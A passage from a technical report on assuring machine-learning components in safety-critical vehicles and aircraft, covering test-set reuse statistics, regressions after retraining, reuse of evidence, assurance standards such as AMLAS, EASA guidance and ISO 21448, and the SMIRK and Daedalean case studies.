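The safest remedy is a fresh test set for every version, but this takes a lot of data. Testing twenty versions, each with a claim of less than 1 failure in 10,000, would need 600,000 trials. Fresh data is hardest to collect for rare slices, because the team would have to find new children in dark coats, on new streets at dusk, for each version.

A sequestered test set stays with an independent group, which runs each version itself and tells the developers only whether it passed. Dwork and colleagues show why short answers help. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, they can raise the probability of a misleading result by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A team that stops at the first pass does better still, because every earlier answer was "fail" and there is only one such sequence. It can therefore divide the 5 per cent among its attempts even though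 it chooses each version after seeing the previous answer. With 20 attempts at 0.25 per cent each, a claim of less than 1 per cent needs

n = ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 ≈ 600

recorded approaches without a failure. Twice as many approaches thus allow 20 attempts instead of one. In return, the developers learn nothing about why a version failed, so they need a second set that they can inspect freely. The calculation also stops being valid if somebody in the independent group mentions that most of the misses were cyclists.

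Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When developers request a version's miss rate, the algorithm compares the rate on the training set with the rate on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the developers learn only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results. In the experiment with random data, this method prevented the false 63 per cent result.

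The guarantee needs a very large holdout. One sufficient size in the proof is

n = 1536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

where B is the budget, m the number of questions, β the permitted probability of a wrong answer and τ the permitted error. For 20 questions, a budget of five, a β of 5 per cent and an error of two percentage points, this comes to about 142 million images. Twenty fresh sets could give the same accuracy with about 170,000 images in total. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the values in their proof for direct use, and in their own experiment they chose a looser threshold of 0.04. An answer could then be off by four percentage points, which is too much for a detector that misses 5 per cent.

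A neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly would also use up the budget quickly, because its results on the training and holdout sets would nearly always differ. The method allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal a difference. It therefore suits automated tuning with thousands of small questions better than a choice among 20 releases.

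### Regressions after retraining

Even accurate failure rates for two versions don't show whether they fail in the same cases. A regression is a case that an earlier version handled correctly and a later one gets wrong. If the old and new versions of a detector each miss 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, but both miss only 300 of the same pedestrians, the update has introduced 200 regressions without changing the miss rate.

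Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured regressions in image classifiers. They call a regression a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values were both 78.3 per cent accurate on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If the flips were equally common in both directions, replacing one network with the other would cause regressions on 5.2 per cent of images. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 still caused regressions on about 3 per cent of images.

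To reduce regressions, they trained new networks with focal distillation, which penalizes differences between the new network's output and the old one's, more heavily for images that the old network classified correctly. They compared this with giving those images more weight in ordinary training, and with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks.

| Training method (ImageNet) | Error rate of new version | Negative flip rate | Share of errors that are regressions |
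|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% | 21% |
| More weight on images the old version got right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 19% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 8% |
| Ensembles for both versions | 25.98% | 1.70% | 7% |

The last column divides the negative flip rate by the new version's error rate, a measure from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022). The result is the share of the new version's errors that the old version did not make.

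Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the regressions but slightly raised the error rate. The ensembles did better, but with 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, they may be too slow for a car that has to process ten images a second. Extra weight alone is unreliable, since it raised the negative flip rate from 7.77 to 11.07 per cent on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. All these experiments tested the classification of single photographs, so they don't show how well the methods would work for a detector in a moving car.

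*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that updates can also cause regressions in robustness, so a new version may be easier to mislead with altered inputs even if its accuracy is no worse.

Even the best of these rates is high for safety. To show that an update has broken fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cases that used to work, a team needs about 3,000 such cases with no regressions, by the rule of three. It should count regressions separately in each slice, because 200 new misses spread over all pedestrians are a different problem from 200 new misses of children. In the TaxiNet retraining that made performance worse, the overall success rate revealed the harm, but gains elsewhere could have hidden a smaller loss in one slice.

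### Whether old evidence can support a new version

A retrained network can fail on inputs that the previous version handled correctly, so the strict rule is to restart the count of tests after each retraining. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

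Strict counting also gives teams an incentive to leave faults unrepaired. Suppose a component fails once near the end of 30,000 trials. If the team leaves it alone, about 17,000 more clean trials will restore the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, or somewhat more if the team had not planned for this in advance. If the team repairs the fault, it needs another 30,000 clean trials. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the redesign after a fatal failure could make the earlier data obsolete.

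Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to keep part of the old evidence. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In the conservative version, an assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 90 per cent confident that the failure rate meets a target. The method then finds the least favourable distribution that fits these beliefs. If θ is the assessor's confidence in the target rate ε, and p is the higher rate in the claim, the confidence in the claim after n clean trials is at least

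θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. US drivers caused about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than US drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

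They then asked how far the new version, B, must drive if the old version, A, has completed those 69 million miles. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | Further miles B needs without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80 per cent confidence, B needs more miles than A did. Zhao and colleagues explain that A benefited from a strong belief that it met the target, whereas B has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than A. Also at this level, more clean miles by A eventually increase the miles B has to drive, because a longer perfect record makes it more likely that A is exceptionally safe, and B could then be worse than A and also fail to meet the claim.

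The argument therefore depends on the evidence that B is no worse than A. Salako and colleagues discuss several kinds. If engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action, B should fail to act only in situations where A also failed. The claim is then strong for failures to act, but the monitor could make needless braking more common. If engineers fix known defects, their confidence in the claim should reflect how often similar fixes have made a system worse. Retraining a network counts as a fix, and the results on negative flips make 99 per cent confidence hard to defend without directly comparing the two versions. A team that can choose between retraining and adding a simple monitor may therefore keep more of its old evidence by adding the monitor.

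Evidence gathered in one set of conditions can count for much less in another, even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Adverse conditions make up 14 per cent of the winter scenarios and 9 per cent of the summer ones, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Adding those 1,000 to 200 failure-free summer scenarios raises confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 0.844 to about 0.899, and further winter driving adds little. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

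Another approach is change impact analysis, in which engineers trace which requirements, parts and tests a change could affect, and repeat only those tests. They may also agree on the retests with a regulator in advance. In ordinary software, they can trace the effects of a change through the code. Retraining can change every parameter of a network, so they have no comparable way to show that adding images of dusk to the training data leaves its behaviour at noon unchanged. The analysis is more useful for the rest of the system. Measurements of the brakes remain valid, and so does a proof about the controller if the retrained network still satisfies the contract the proof relies on. The team has to test the network against that contract again.

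### Driving and flight data are rarely independent

All these bounds assume that trials are independent, or nearly so. For road testing, this means each mile has the same probability of failure whatever happened in the mile before. Zhao and colleagues use this assumption as an approximation and acknowledge that changing road conditions and updates to the car can violate it.

The upper bound on the miss rate depends on what the team counts as a trial. Suppose it has 30,000 camera frames without a miss, taken from 3,000 approaches with ten frames each. If the frames in an approach always succeed or fail together, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. If the team recorded the approaches on 30 evenings, and success depends entirely on the light that evening, the bound is about 10 per cent. TaxiNet's 4,000 random runs have the same problem. They all took place on one simulated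 runway, so for a claim about other airports they are closer to a single trial.

Engineers can try to extract independent cases from operating records. Söhnlein and Saglietti describe a way to do this for automatic gear control software. They select one function and its relevant inputs, look for sequences of runs whose behaviour does not depend on earlier runs, and take a representative, independent subset. This is harder for a driving system that tracks pedestrians from frame to frame, because its output depends on earlier images by design. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, instead include doubt about independence in the calculation. An assessor states their confidence that runs depend on each other, for example that one failure makes another more likely on the next run.

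The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that if a log records failures without their type, even assessors who try to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims. They recommend logging the software version and driving conditions with each decision where possible. Recording the version would also let a team separate the evidence for one version from the evidence for the next.

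When the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the log doesn't record what would have happened without braking, so the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what the car and the other road users would have done, usually in a simulation. Salako and Muhammad do not model the errors in such reconstructions.

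## How standards and assurance processes organise the iteration

After a failed test, a team has to decide which earlier work to reopen and which evidence to collect again. Universities, regulators and standards bodies have published processes that settle some of these decisions in advance. Some are voluntary guidance, while others set conditions for putting a product on the market. All of them call for repeating earlier work, but they differ in how far back a team must go and in how they treat a component already in use.

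### AMLAS: six stages and a safety case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) comes from the University of York and helps engineers build a safety case for an ML component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

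1. *Scoping.* Engineers take the safety requirements of the whole system and allocate some of them to the component.
2. *Requirements.* They translate these into requirements that an ML developer can build to and test, and check that the translation is right.
3. *Data.* They write requirements for the data, generate the data sets and validate them.
4. *Learning.* They train a model and test it.
5. *Verification.* They check whether the model meets its safety requirements on inputs that it has not seen in training.
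6. *Deployment.* They integrate the model into the system and test the two together.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template that sets out a claim, the assumptions behind it and the evidence it needs. Engineers fill in the template with their results, and the completed patterns together form the safety case.

If verification shows that the component violates a safety requirement under some conditions, the team may have to return to the model, the data or the requirements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) advises analysing those conditions first. Suppose the braking car's detector misses children in dark coats at dusk. If the training set contains few such children, the team goes back to stage 3 and collects more data. If the data are adequate but the training went badly, it can keep the data and go back to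 stage 4. If the written requirement never mentioned dusk, the team has to start again from stage 2. Later stages use what earlier ones produce, so a new requirement can affect the data, the model, the tests and every part of the argument that cites them.

An example in the guidance shows how a requirement can be mistranslated. At system level, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 m away. For the ML developers, this becomes a rule about bounding boxes, the rectangles the detector draws around the people it finds. No box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

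This rule sets no limit on boxes that are too small, and a detector that draws no boxes satisfies it. If the car judges distance by the height of the box, a box 10 per cent too tall makes a pedestrian at 50 m seem about 45 m away, so the car brakes early, while a box 10 per cent too short makes the same person seem about 56 m away, so it brakes late. Hawkins and colleagues give the rule only as an illustration, and a real project would need further rules for missed people and undersized boxes. Without them, a detector could meet its requirement in stage 5 but fail in stage 6, when engineers connect it to the brakes, and the team would then have to return to stage 2.

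The ML team cannot fix some failures in any of the six AMLAS stages, because the AMLAS argument rests on the explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers allocated the right requirements to the component. If a track test shows that 50 m is too short on a wet road, the engineers responsible for the whole car have to set a new distance and give it to the ML team.

### The W-shaped process in aviation

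The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the V-model to machine learning (ML) by adding a second V, which makes the process W-shaped. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops ML for aircraft, traces this process to an earlier joint project between the two organisations. EASA's current guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on ML (March 2024), describes the process in detail.

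The first valley leads down from the requirements through data management to training, then up to a check of the trained model. The second leads down to implementation, where engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware. It then leads up through tests of the converted version, which EASA calls the inference model, to a final check of the requirements. The conventional parts of the aircraft go through an ordinary V-model at the same time.

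The process differs from the V-model in what engineers verify. They check the data against written data requirements at every step, and they test the network twice, before and after conversion, because conversion can change its behaviour. Near the end, they also review the verification itself, including whether the test data cover the whole ODD and whether the ODD was right. In the V-model, engineers hope to settle the operating conditions before they build anything.

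If the trained model fails its tests, the team may have to go back and correct or add data, or change the settings of the learning process. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, and the team would then need a new, independent one. The warning fits the statistics of repeated testing, but EASA doesn't explain when a test set becomes invalid. A team that has looked at the images the model missed and chosen new training data to match them should certainly replace the test set. It is less clear whether a team needs to do so if it learned only that the model had failed.

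EASA also asks for an analysis of how much the result of training depends on chance factors such as the random starting values or the replacement of a few data points. This is useful after a repair, because a team that trains several networks on the old data and several on the new can see whether the repair makes more difference than chance does.

### How a finding gets back to the system's engineers

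Developers discover some requirements only while preparing data or training a model. For example, they might find that a network for landing aircraft works only above a certain level of light. This limit is a new requirement that does not come from the aircraft's original ones, and EASA calls it a derived requirement. The developers must pass it to the engineers responsible for the system and for the safety assessment, who must validate it and work out its consequences. The test results also go to the safety assessment, so a worse miss rate than expected can change the estimated risk of the whole system.

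EASA distinguishes the system's operational domain from the ODD of its ML component, which may be narrower. For example, an aircraft might be cleared to land in fog while its camera network is designed only for clear air, so another system has to guide it then. EASA allows engineers to narrow the ODD to the region where the model meets its performance requirements, and suggests that they could stop revising the ODD once the model reaches a required performance.

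Narrowing the ODD could become a way to excuse failures, because almost any network passes if the ODD is small enough. EASA's safeguard is a review in which experts on both the component and the surrounding system check that the ODD's parameters and ranges are correct, complete and remain consistent with what the component is supposed to do. These reviewers would presumably reject a network that recognises runways only at noon, but they might accept a more modest exclusion, so they should also see which failures each exclusion removed from the test results.

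### Which evidence a later change reopens

EASA numbers its objectives and lists which of them apply again when a developer reuses an approved model. It distinguishes four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Data | Learning | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Another airport | New data for the differences in the ODD | Mostly repeated | Mostly repeated |
| Function | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated |
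| Development environment | Newer version of the training software | No new data | Repeated | Repeated |
| Hardware on board | Different processor | No new data | No change | Repeated |

The list saves the most work when only the processor changes, since the data and the trained model stay the same. New training software reopens all the learning objectives, even though it looks like a minor update. This makes sense because the new software can produce a different network from the same data.

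The four changes do not include retraining on examples of failures with the same function and ODD. The closest case in the concept paper is transfer learning, where developers continue training an existing model for a new or adapted task. Nearly all the objectives for data, learning and implementation apply to transfer learning. They probably also apply when a team adds 2,000 images of children at dusk, though the team can reuse requirements and data that the repair does not change.

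To know which evidence is still valid, the team has to know exactly what produced each version. EASA therefore requires developers to version-control the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data. It rules out online learning, in which a component keeps learning during operation, because the component would change without any of these checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also intends to begin with models that stay fixed after deployment, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins.

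Bezzecchi and colleagues add that approval does not automatically carry over when the hardware or the development environment changes. The developer has to analyse the impact of the change and identify which objectives to reassess. They also report that EASA will initially accept ML only in parts with an assurance level below A and B, aviation's two highest levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

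### Where the aviation rules stand

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA has begun to turn it into regulation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

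The next version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, is also a draft. EASA (2026) released it for a ten-week consultation that ended on 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), symbolic AI, and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue that would support future rulemaking.

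A joint industry committee of the engineering society SAE and the European aviation equipment body EUROCAE has been developing a companion standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The process standard is meant to give developers an agreed way to show a regulator that they have developed an ML component properly. EASA's 2024 guidance depends on it to some extent, because the agency expected the committee's work to refine its own suggestions for data requirements.

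ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been developing a cross-industry series on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC 22440. It follows their 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which surveyed methods without setting requirements. The series is meant to provide requirements, guidance on applying them and worked examples.

### From evaluation to functional modification in ISO 21448

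For road vehicles, ISO 21448 organises the iteration around scenarios, which it sorts by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For example, when a test reveals the detector's weakness with a child in a dark coat at dusk, that scenario moves from unknown hazardous to known hazardous. The engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

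Developers start from the specification and design of the function, identify its hazards, and look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is unacceptable, they modify the function. They can improve a sensor or an algorithm, restrict where or how the function operates, hand control to the driver in some situations, or make foreseeable misuse less likely. They then update the specification and design and repeat the analysis.

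Once the analysis gives an acceptable result, the engineers plan the tests. They first evaluate the known scenarios, then look for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances on public roads. If either step gives an unacceptable result, they return to functional modification. For the braking car, this could mean retraining the detector, adding a thermal camera or lowering the speed at dusk. The engineers consider these options together because they are redesigning the whole function, whereas a team working only on the ML component may think first of collecting more images.

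The standard distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which limits the risk, from the validation target, which sets how much evidence the team needs to show that it has met the criterion. For a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 approaches, the target could be 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. After a modification, the team must decide how much of this evidence remains valid. Monitoring continues once the cars are on the road, and a newly discovered hazard restarts the cycle.

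ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, complements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 by addressing what is specific to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It describes how to translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI system, and it defines a separate life cycle for data sets, from requirements and design through collection and checking to maintenance. It also covers safety analysis of the AI system, confidence in the tools used to develop it, monitoring in operation and the assurance argument.

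ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 work at different levels. Under ISO 21448, the team may decide that the detector must work better at dusk. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team turns that decision into one requirement for the detector and another for the data, then checks the new data set before training on it. If the data set passes its checks but the detector still misses children, the data requirement was probably inadequate, and the team should revise it before collecting more of the same images.

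### Approving changes before they happen

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States can ask for approval of certain future changes when they seek approval of the device itself. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve such changes in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts. The first describes the planned modifications, the second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

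In an FDA example, a manufacturer has a plan for updating software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects at least as many unstable patients. The manufacturer can release an update without a new submission if it passes the agreed tests, but must not release it under the plan if it fails. If the developers then discover that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, they have to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover this new claim.

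Fixing the acceptance criteria before training the update makes it harder for the manufacturer to adjust a requirement to suit a disappointing result. This doesn't prevent regressions by itself, so the plan would also need a criterion for each important group of patients and a limit on the share of previously detected patients the update may miss.

The European standards organisation ETSI also addresses the period after release in TS 104 008 (2026), its specification for continuous auditing. An auditor turns the requirements into measurable criteria, collects evidence as the system changes, much of it automatically, and repeats the assessment instead of doing it only once before release. This suits frequently updated components, but the audit, like a search over recorded attributes, can find only problems that its measurements reflect.

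The main documents compare as follows:

| Document | What triggers another round | What the team reopens | Updates after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A violated safety requirement, or a finding in any other stage | The model, data or ML requirements, and the matching parts of the safety case | The stages end with deployment, so an update means repeating those it affects |
| EASA, Issue 02 | A shortfall in the model's tests | Data or learning process, and possibly the test set | The kind of change determines which objectives apply again, and online learning is excluded |
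| ISO 21448 | Unacceptable risk in a known or newly found scenario | Specification and design of the function, then analysis and tests | Monitoring can lead to another modification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses found in safety analysis, testing or operation | Requirements for the AI system, data sets or model | Monitoring in operation, with renewed evidence for changes |
| FDA change control plan | A modification described in the plan | Data, training and tests named in the plan | No new submission inside the plan, a new one outside it |
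| ETSI TS 104 008 | A change to the system or a new round of measurements | The evidence and the assessment based on it | The audit continues throughout use |

### Which tools suffice, and when to stop

Engineers can fairly object that these processes require them to iterate without specifying which tools are good enough or when they may stop. EASA, for example, suggests judging whether a data set is complete by dividing the ODD into cells, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the data points in each. For the completeness of testing, it asks for an evaluation that covers all pairs of ODD parameters. This is a far weaker demand, because a few well-chosen images can cover every pair and still leave most cells empty. EASA also asks for the test set to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness", but sets no figure for that level.

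In conventional avionics, engineers test until they have exercised a required proportion of the program's code, which partly answers the question of when to stop. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this criterion fails for neural networks because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage.

EASA also asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. One formula it offers uses the size of the training set, N, and the VC dimension, d, which measures how complicated a pattern a family of models can fit. With probability 1 − δ, the difference in error rate is less than

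√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

With 100 million training images, the limit for a family with a VC dimension of one million would be 23 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a detector that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians. Reducing the limit to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large.

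It therefore also accepts limits derived from testing, which don't depend on the complexity of the model. About 15,000 independent test images are enough for a margin of one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, according to the formula for perception contracts. This holds only if the images weren't used to develop the model, so each repair may require new ones.

EASA leaves the choice of tools open mainly because research has not settled which ones work. A report on EASA's website notes that the concept papers identify several areas that need more research to find efficient and practicable methods. MLEAP, an EU research project on approving ML in aviation, concluded that engineers have to assess the completeness of data case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgement. EASA describes many of its suggested methods as "anticipated" and expected MLEAP and the industry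 standards to refine them. The FAA goes further, agreeing with each developer on the evidence for a particular product and leaving broader standards until later.

AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk because safety depends on the system and its surroundings. Failing to detect a pedestrian is less dangerous if a radar would still stop the car. Hawkins and colleagues therefore expect the system's engineers to supply the risk targets. These can come from an existing system's performance, other standards, or the views of experts and users.

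These are good reasons not to put one miss rate or one mandatory tool into a general standard. A requirement for 30,000 test approaches would be excessive for a parking aid at walking pace and perhaps too weak for a driverless bus. A standard can still require each team to choose its own limits before testing, and EASA partly does this. Developers have to record the expected performance on the training, validation and test data when they plan the training. For checks on whether data are representative, EASA advises setting the requirements for a method before choosing it, so that nobody justifies the choice afterwards.

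EASA's conference paper also gives a rule for tools that use AI. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if a safety activity relies on the output without that check. The degree of qualification should match the risk. A team could therefore use a vision-language model to suggest slices of data where the component performs poorly, and confirm each one by hand. The team would need much stronger evidence about the model before using its unchecked labels to claim that the test set contains enough children.

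The rules on when to stop iterating are weaker. EASA allows developers to repeat training and validation until the model reaches the expected performance. The separate test set protects against a lucky validation score, but only until a version fails on it and the team tries again. EASA's warning about invalid test sets applies to these repeated attempts but does not limit their number. Developers already have to submit a learning assurance plan. In it, they could state how many versions they may run on one test set, how they will divide the permitted error among the attempts, and who will hold the new data if every attempt fails.

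## Industrial case reports and interview studies

Case reports can show what happens when a team tries to follow the standards for carrying a failure back into its requirements, design and data. Companies have reasons to keep such reports private, because an honest one lists the failures of a product they want to sell. The fullest report in this section covers a braking system that runs only in a simulator, so its builders could publish nearly everything about it, including its errors.

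### SMIRK, a braking system with a public safety case

SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians, built by the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies in a two-year project. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its safety case. The team also released the code and 185 GB of images. They followed AMLAS, a six-stage assurance process from the University of York, and believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of it by anyone other than its creators.

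The ODD is deliberately small. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data. It was trained to compress and reconstruct the training images, so it reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error is large, the object counts as an anomaly and the car doesn't brake.

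The team started with a hazard workshop. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team therefore limited both errors. The component may miss pedestrians within 50 m in at most 7 per cent of images, and produce at most one false positive within 80 m per 1,000 images.

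The developers trained the detector on three simulated adults, with some cylinders as examples of objects that are not people. They set its confidence threshold so that it met the false-positive limit on these data. On the internal test data, which contained cones and spheres, the detector exceeded the limit fourfold, with 0.42 per cent. Adding the anomaly detector reduced this to 0.012 per cent. Engineers who had not worked on the model then tested it on a third data set:

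| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 1% of five-frame sequences with more than one miss | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone failed the first requirement but met it when combined with the anomaly detector. The team had planned the anomaly detector from the beginning, so it was not a repair prompted by the failed test. Adding it made misses within 50 m about 18 times as frequent.

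In the last row of the table, the test limit differs from the written requirement. The requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail, but the test allowed 3 per cent. The complete component meets the test limit but not the written one. The discrepancy may be a slip, or the team may have relaxed the limit and forgotten to update the specification. The paper doesn't explain it, so an assessor couldn't tell whether the change was justified.

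False positives at this level are also a poor measure of ghost braking. The test counts a detection as false if its box overlaps the correct box too little, even when the box contains a pedestrian. With the anomaly detector in place, all 13 remaining false positives in the internal test were of this kind, and braking would have been the right response. Borg and colleagues spent considerable time explaining this to their project members and recommend that other teams train their staff in what the measures mean.

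### What the SMIRK team revised

The anomaly detector originally examined the whole camera image. It detected nightfall and heavy fog, but a cone on the road was too small in the image to change the reconstruction error much. The team tried three ways of cropping the image around the object and kept the most successful, which stretches the crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The new version can reject a cone but is presumably worse at detecting nightfall.

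The team then found that the anomaly detector could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, which they attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared four cut-off distances and chose to use the detector only for objects at least 10 m away. The requirement to reject unfamiliar objects has no exception for closer objects, so the finding changed the design but not the specification. The team could also have collected more close-up images.

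The training data was also changed to include the cylinders, because without them the detector could not learn to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. Real recordings are full of bins, signs and bushes from which a network can learn what is not a pedestrian, but a simulator contains only the objects somebody adds. Borg and colleagues consider how to specify such negative examples for simulated data an open question.

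Two requirements came from a formal inspection rather than a test. Reviewers read the specification separately, then met to compare findings. As a result, the team added requirements that the component recognise pedestrians of any size and any appearance. None of the documented revisions includes the full sequence of a failed test, a changed requirement and a new test.

### The missed road worker

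The published figures contain a failure that the paper doesn't discuss. The independent test set shows three people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. Each person appears in about a third of the images, so the component missed the worker in 8 to 9 per cent of his images within 50 m and would exceed the 7 per cent limit if that limit were applied to him alone.

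The paper reports these misses under "males", and he is the only man in the set. It analyses children more closely because they were the hardest for the detector to recognise at long range. The team chose its slices by sex and age, partly for fairness, and no slice covered clothing.

The probable cause is that the training data contained nobody in work clothes. If so, the anomaly detector worked as intended, because the worker differed from the training data. The fault is in the requirements. The component must recognise every pedestrian in the ODD and also reject whatever looks unfamiliar, and these requirements conflict when a pedestrian looks unfamiliar. The system also keeps treating an object as an anomaly once it has rejected it, so a single wrong decision could make the car ignore the worker for the rest of the approach.

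The car did brake for the worker in all four system tests that included him, and in all four repeats with slightly different values. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31 per cent. The team had only one road worker figure, so if it made the obvious repair of adding him to the training data, it would need a different one to test whether the repair had worked.

Another result suggests a problem outside the ML component. The team tested 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen to cover every pair of conditions, and the car hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian 20 m ahead ran at 3 m/s towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which left about a second before impact. A second of full braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second, but it hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. The test measured the system's delay from the moment the radar reported an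 imminent collision, so it could not have revealed a late radar report. A run passed if the car started to brake, so this one passed despite the collision. Engineers following up this failure should check the radar and the pass criterion before they retrain the detector.

### Runway guidance and driverless trains

In aviation, the Swiss company Daedalean and the European regulator EASA conducted a joint study that used a system for detecting other aircraft, according to the aviation news service AIN (2021). Daedalean also worked with the US regulator, the FAA, on a separate project about its runway guidance system, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from camera images.

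Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe how Daedalean took a landing guidance system through the W-shaped process. In March 2021, with FAA researchers present, they tested it in Florida on two flights with 18 approaches. According to a notice published by AVweb (2022), the system identified runways it had been trained on and runways it had not. Balduzzi et al. also measure how long the network's errors remain correlated, which matters because bad estimates tend to come in runs.

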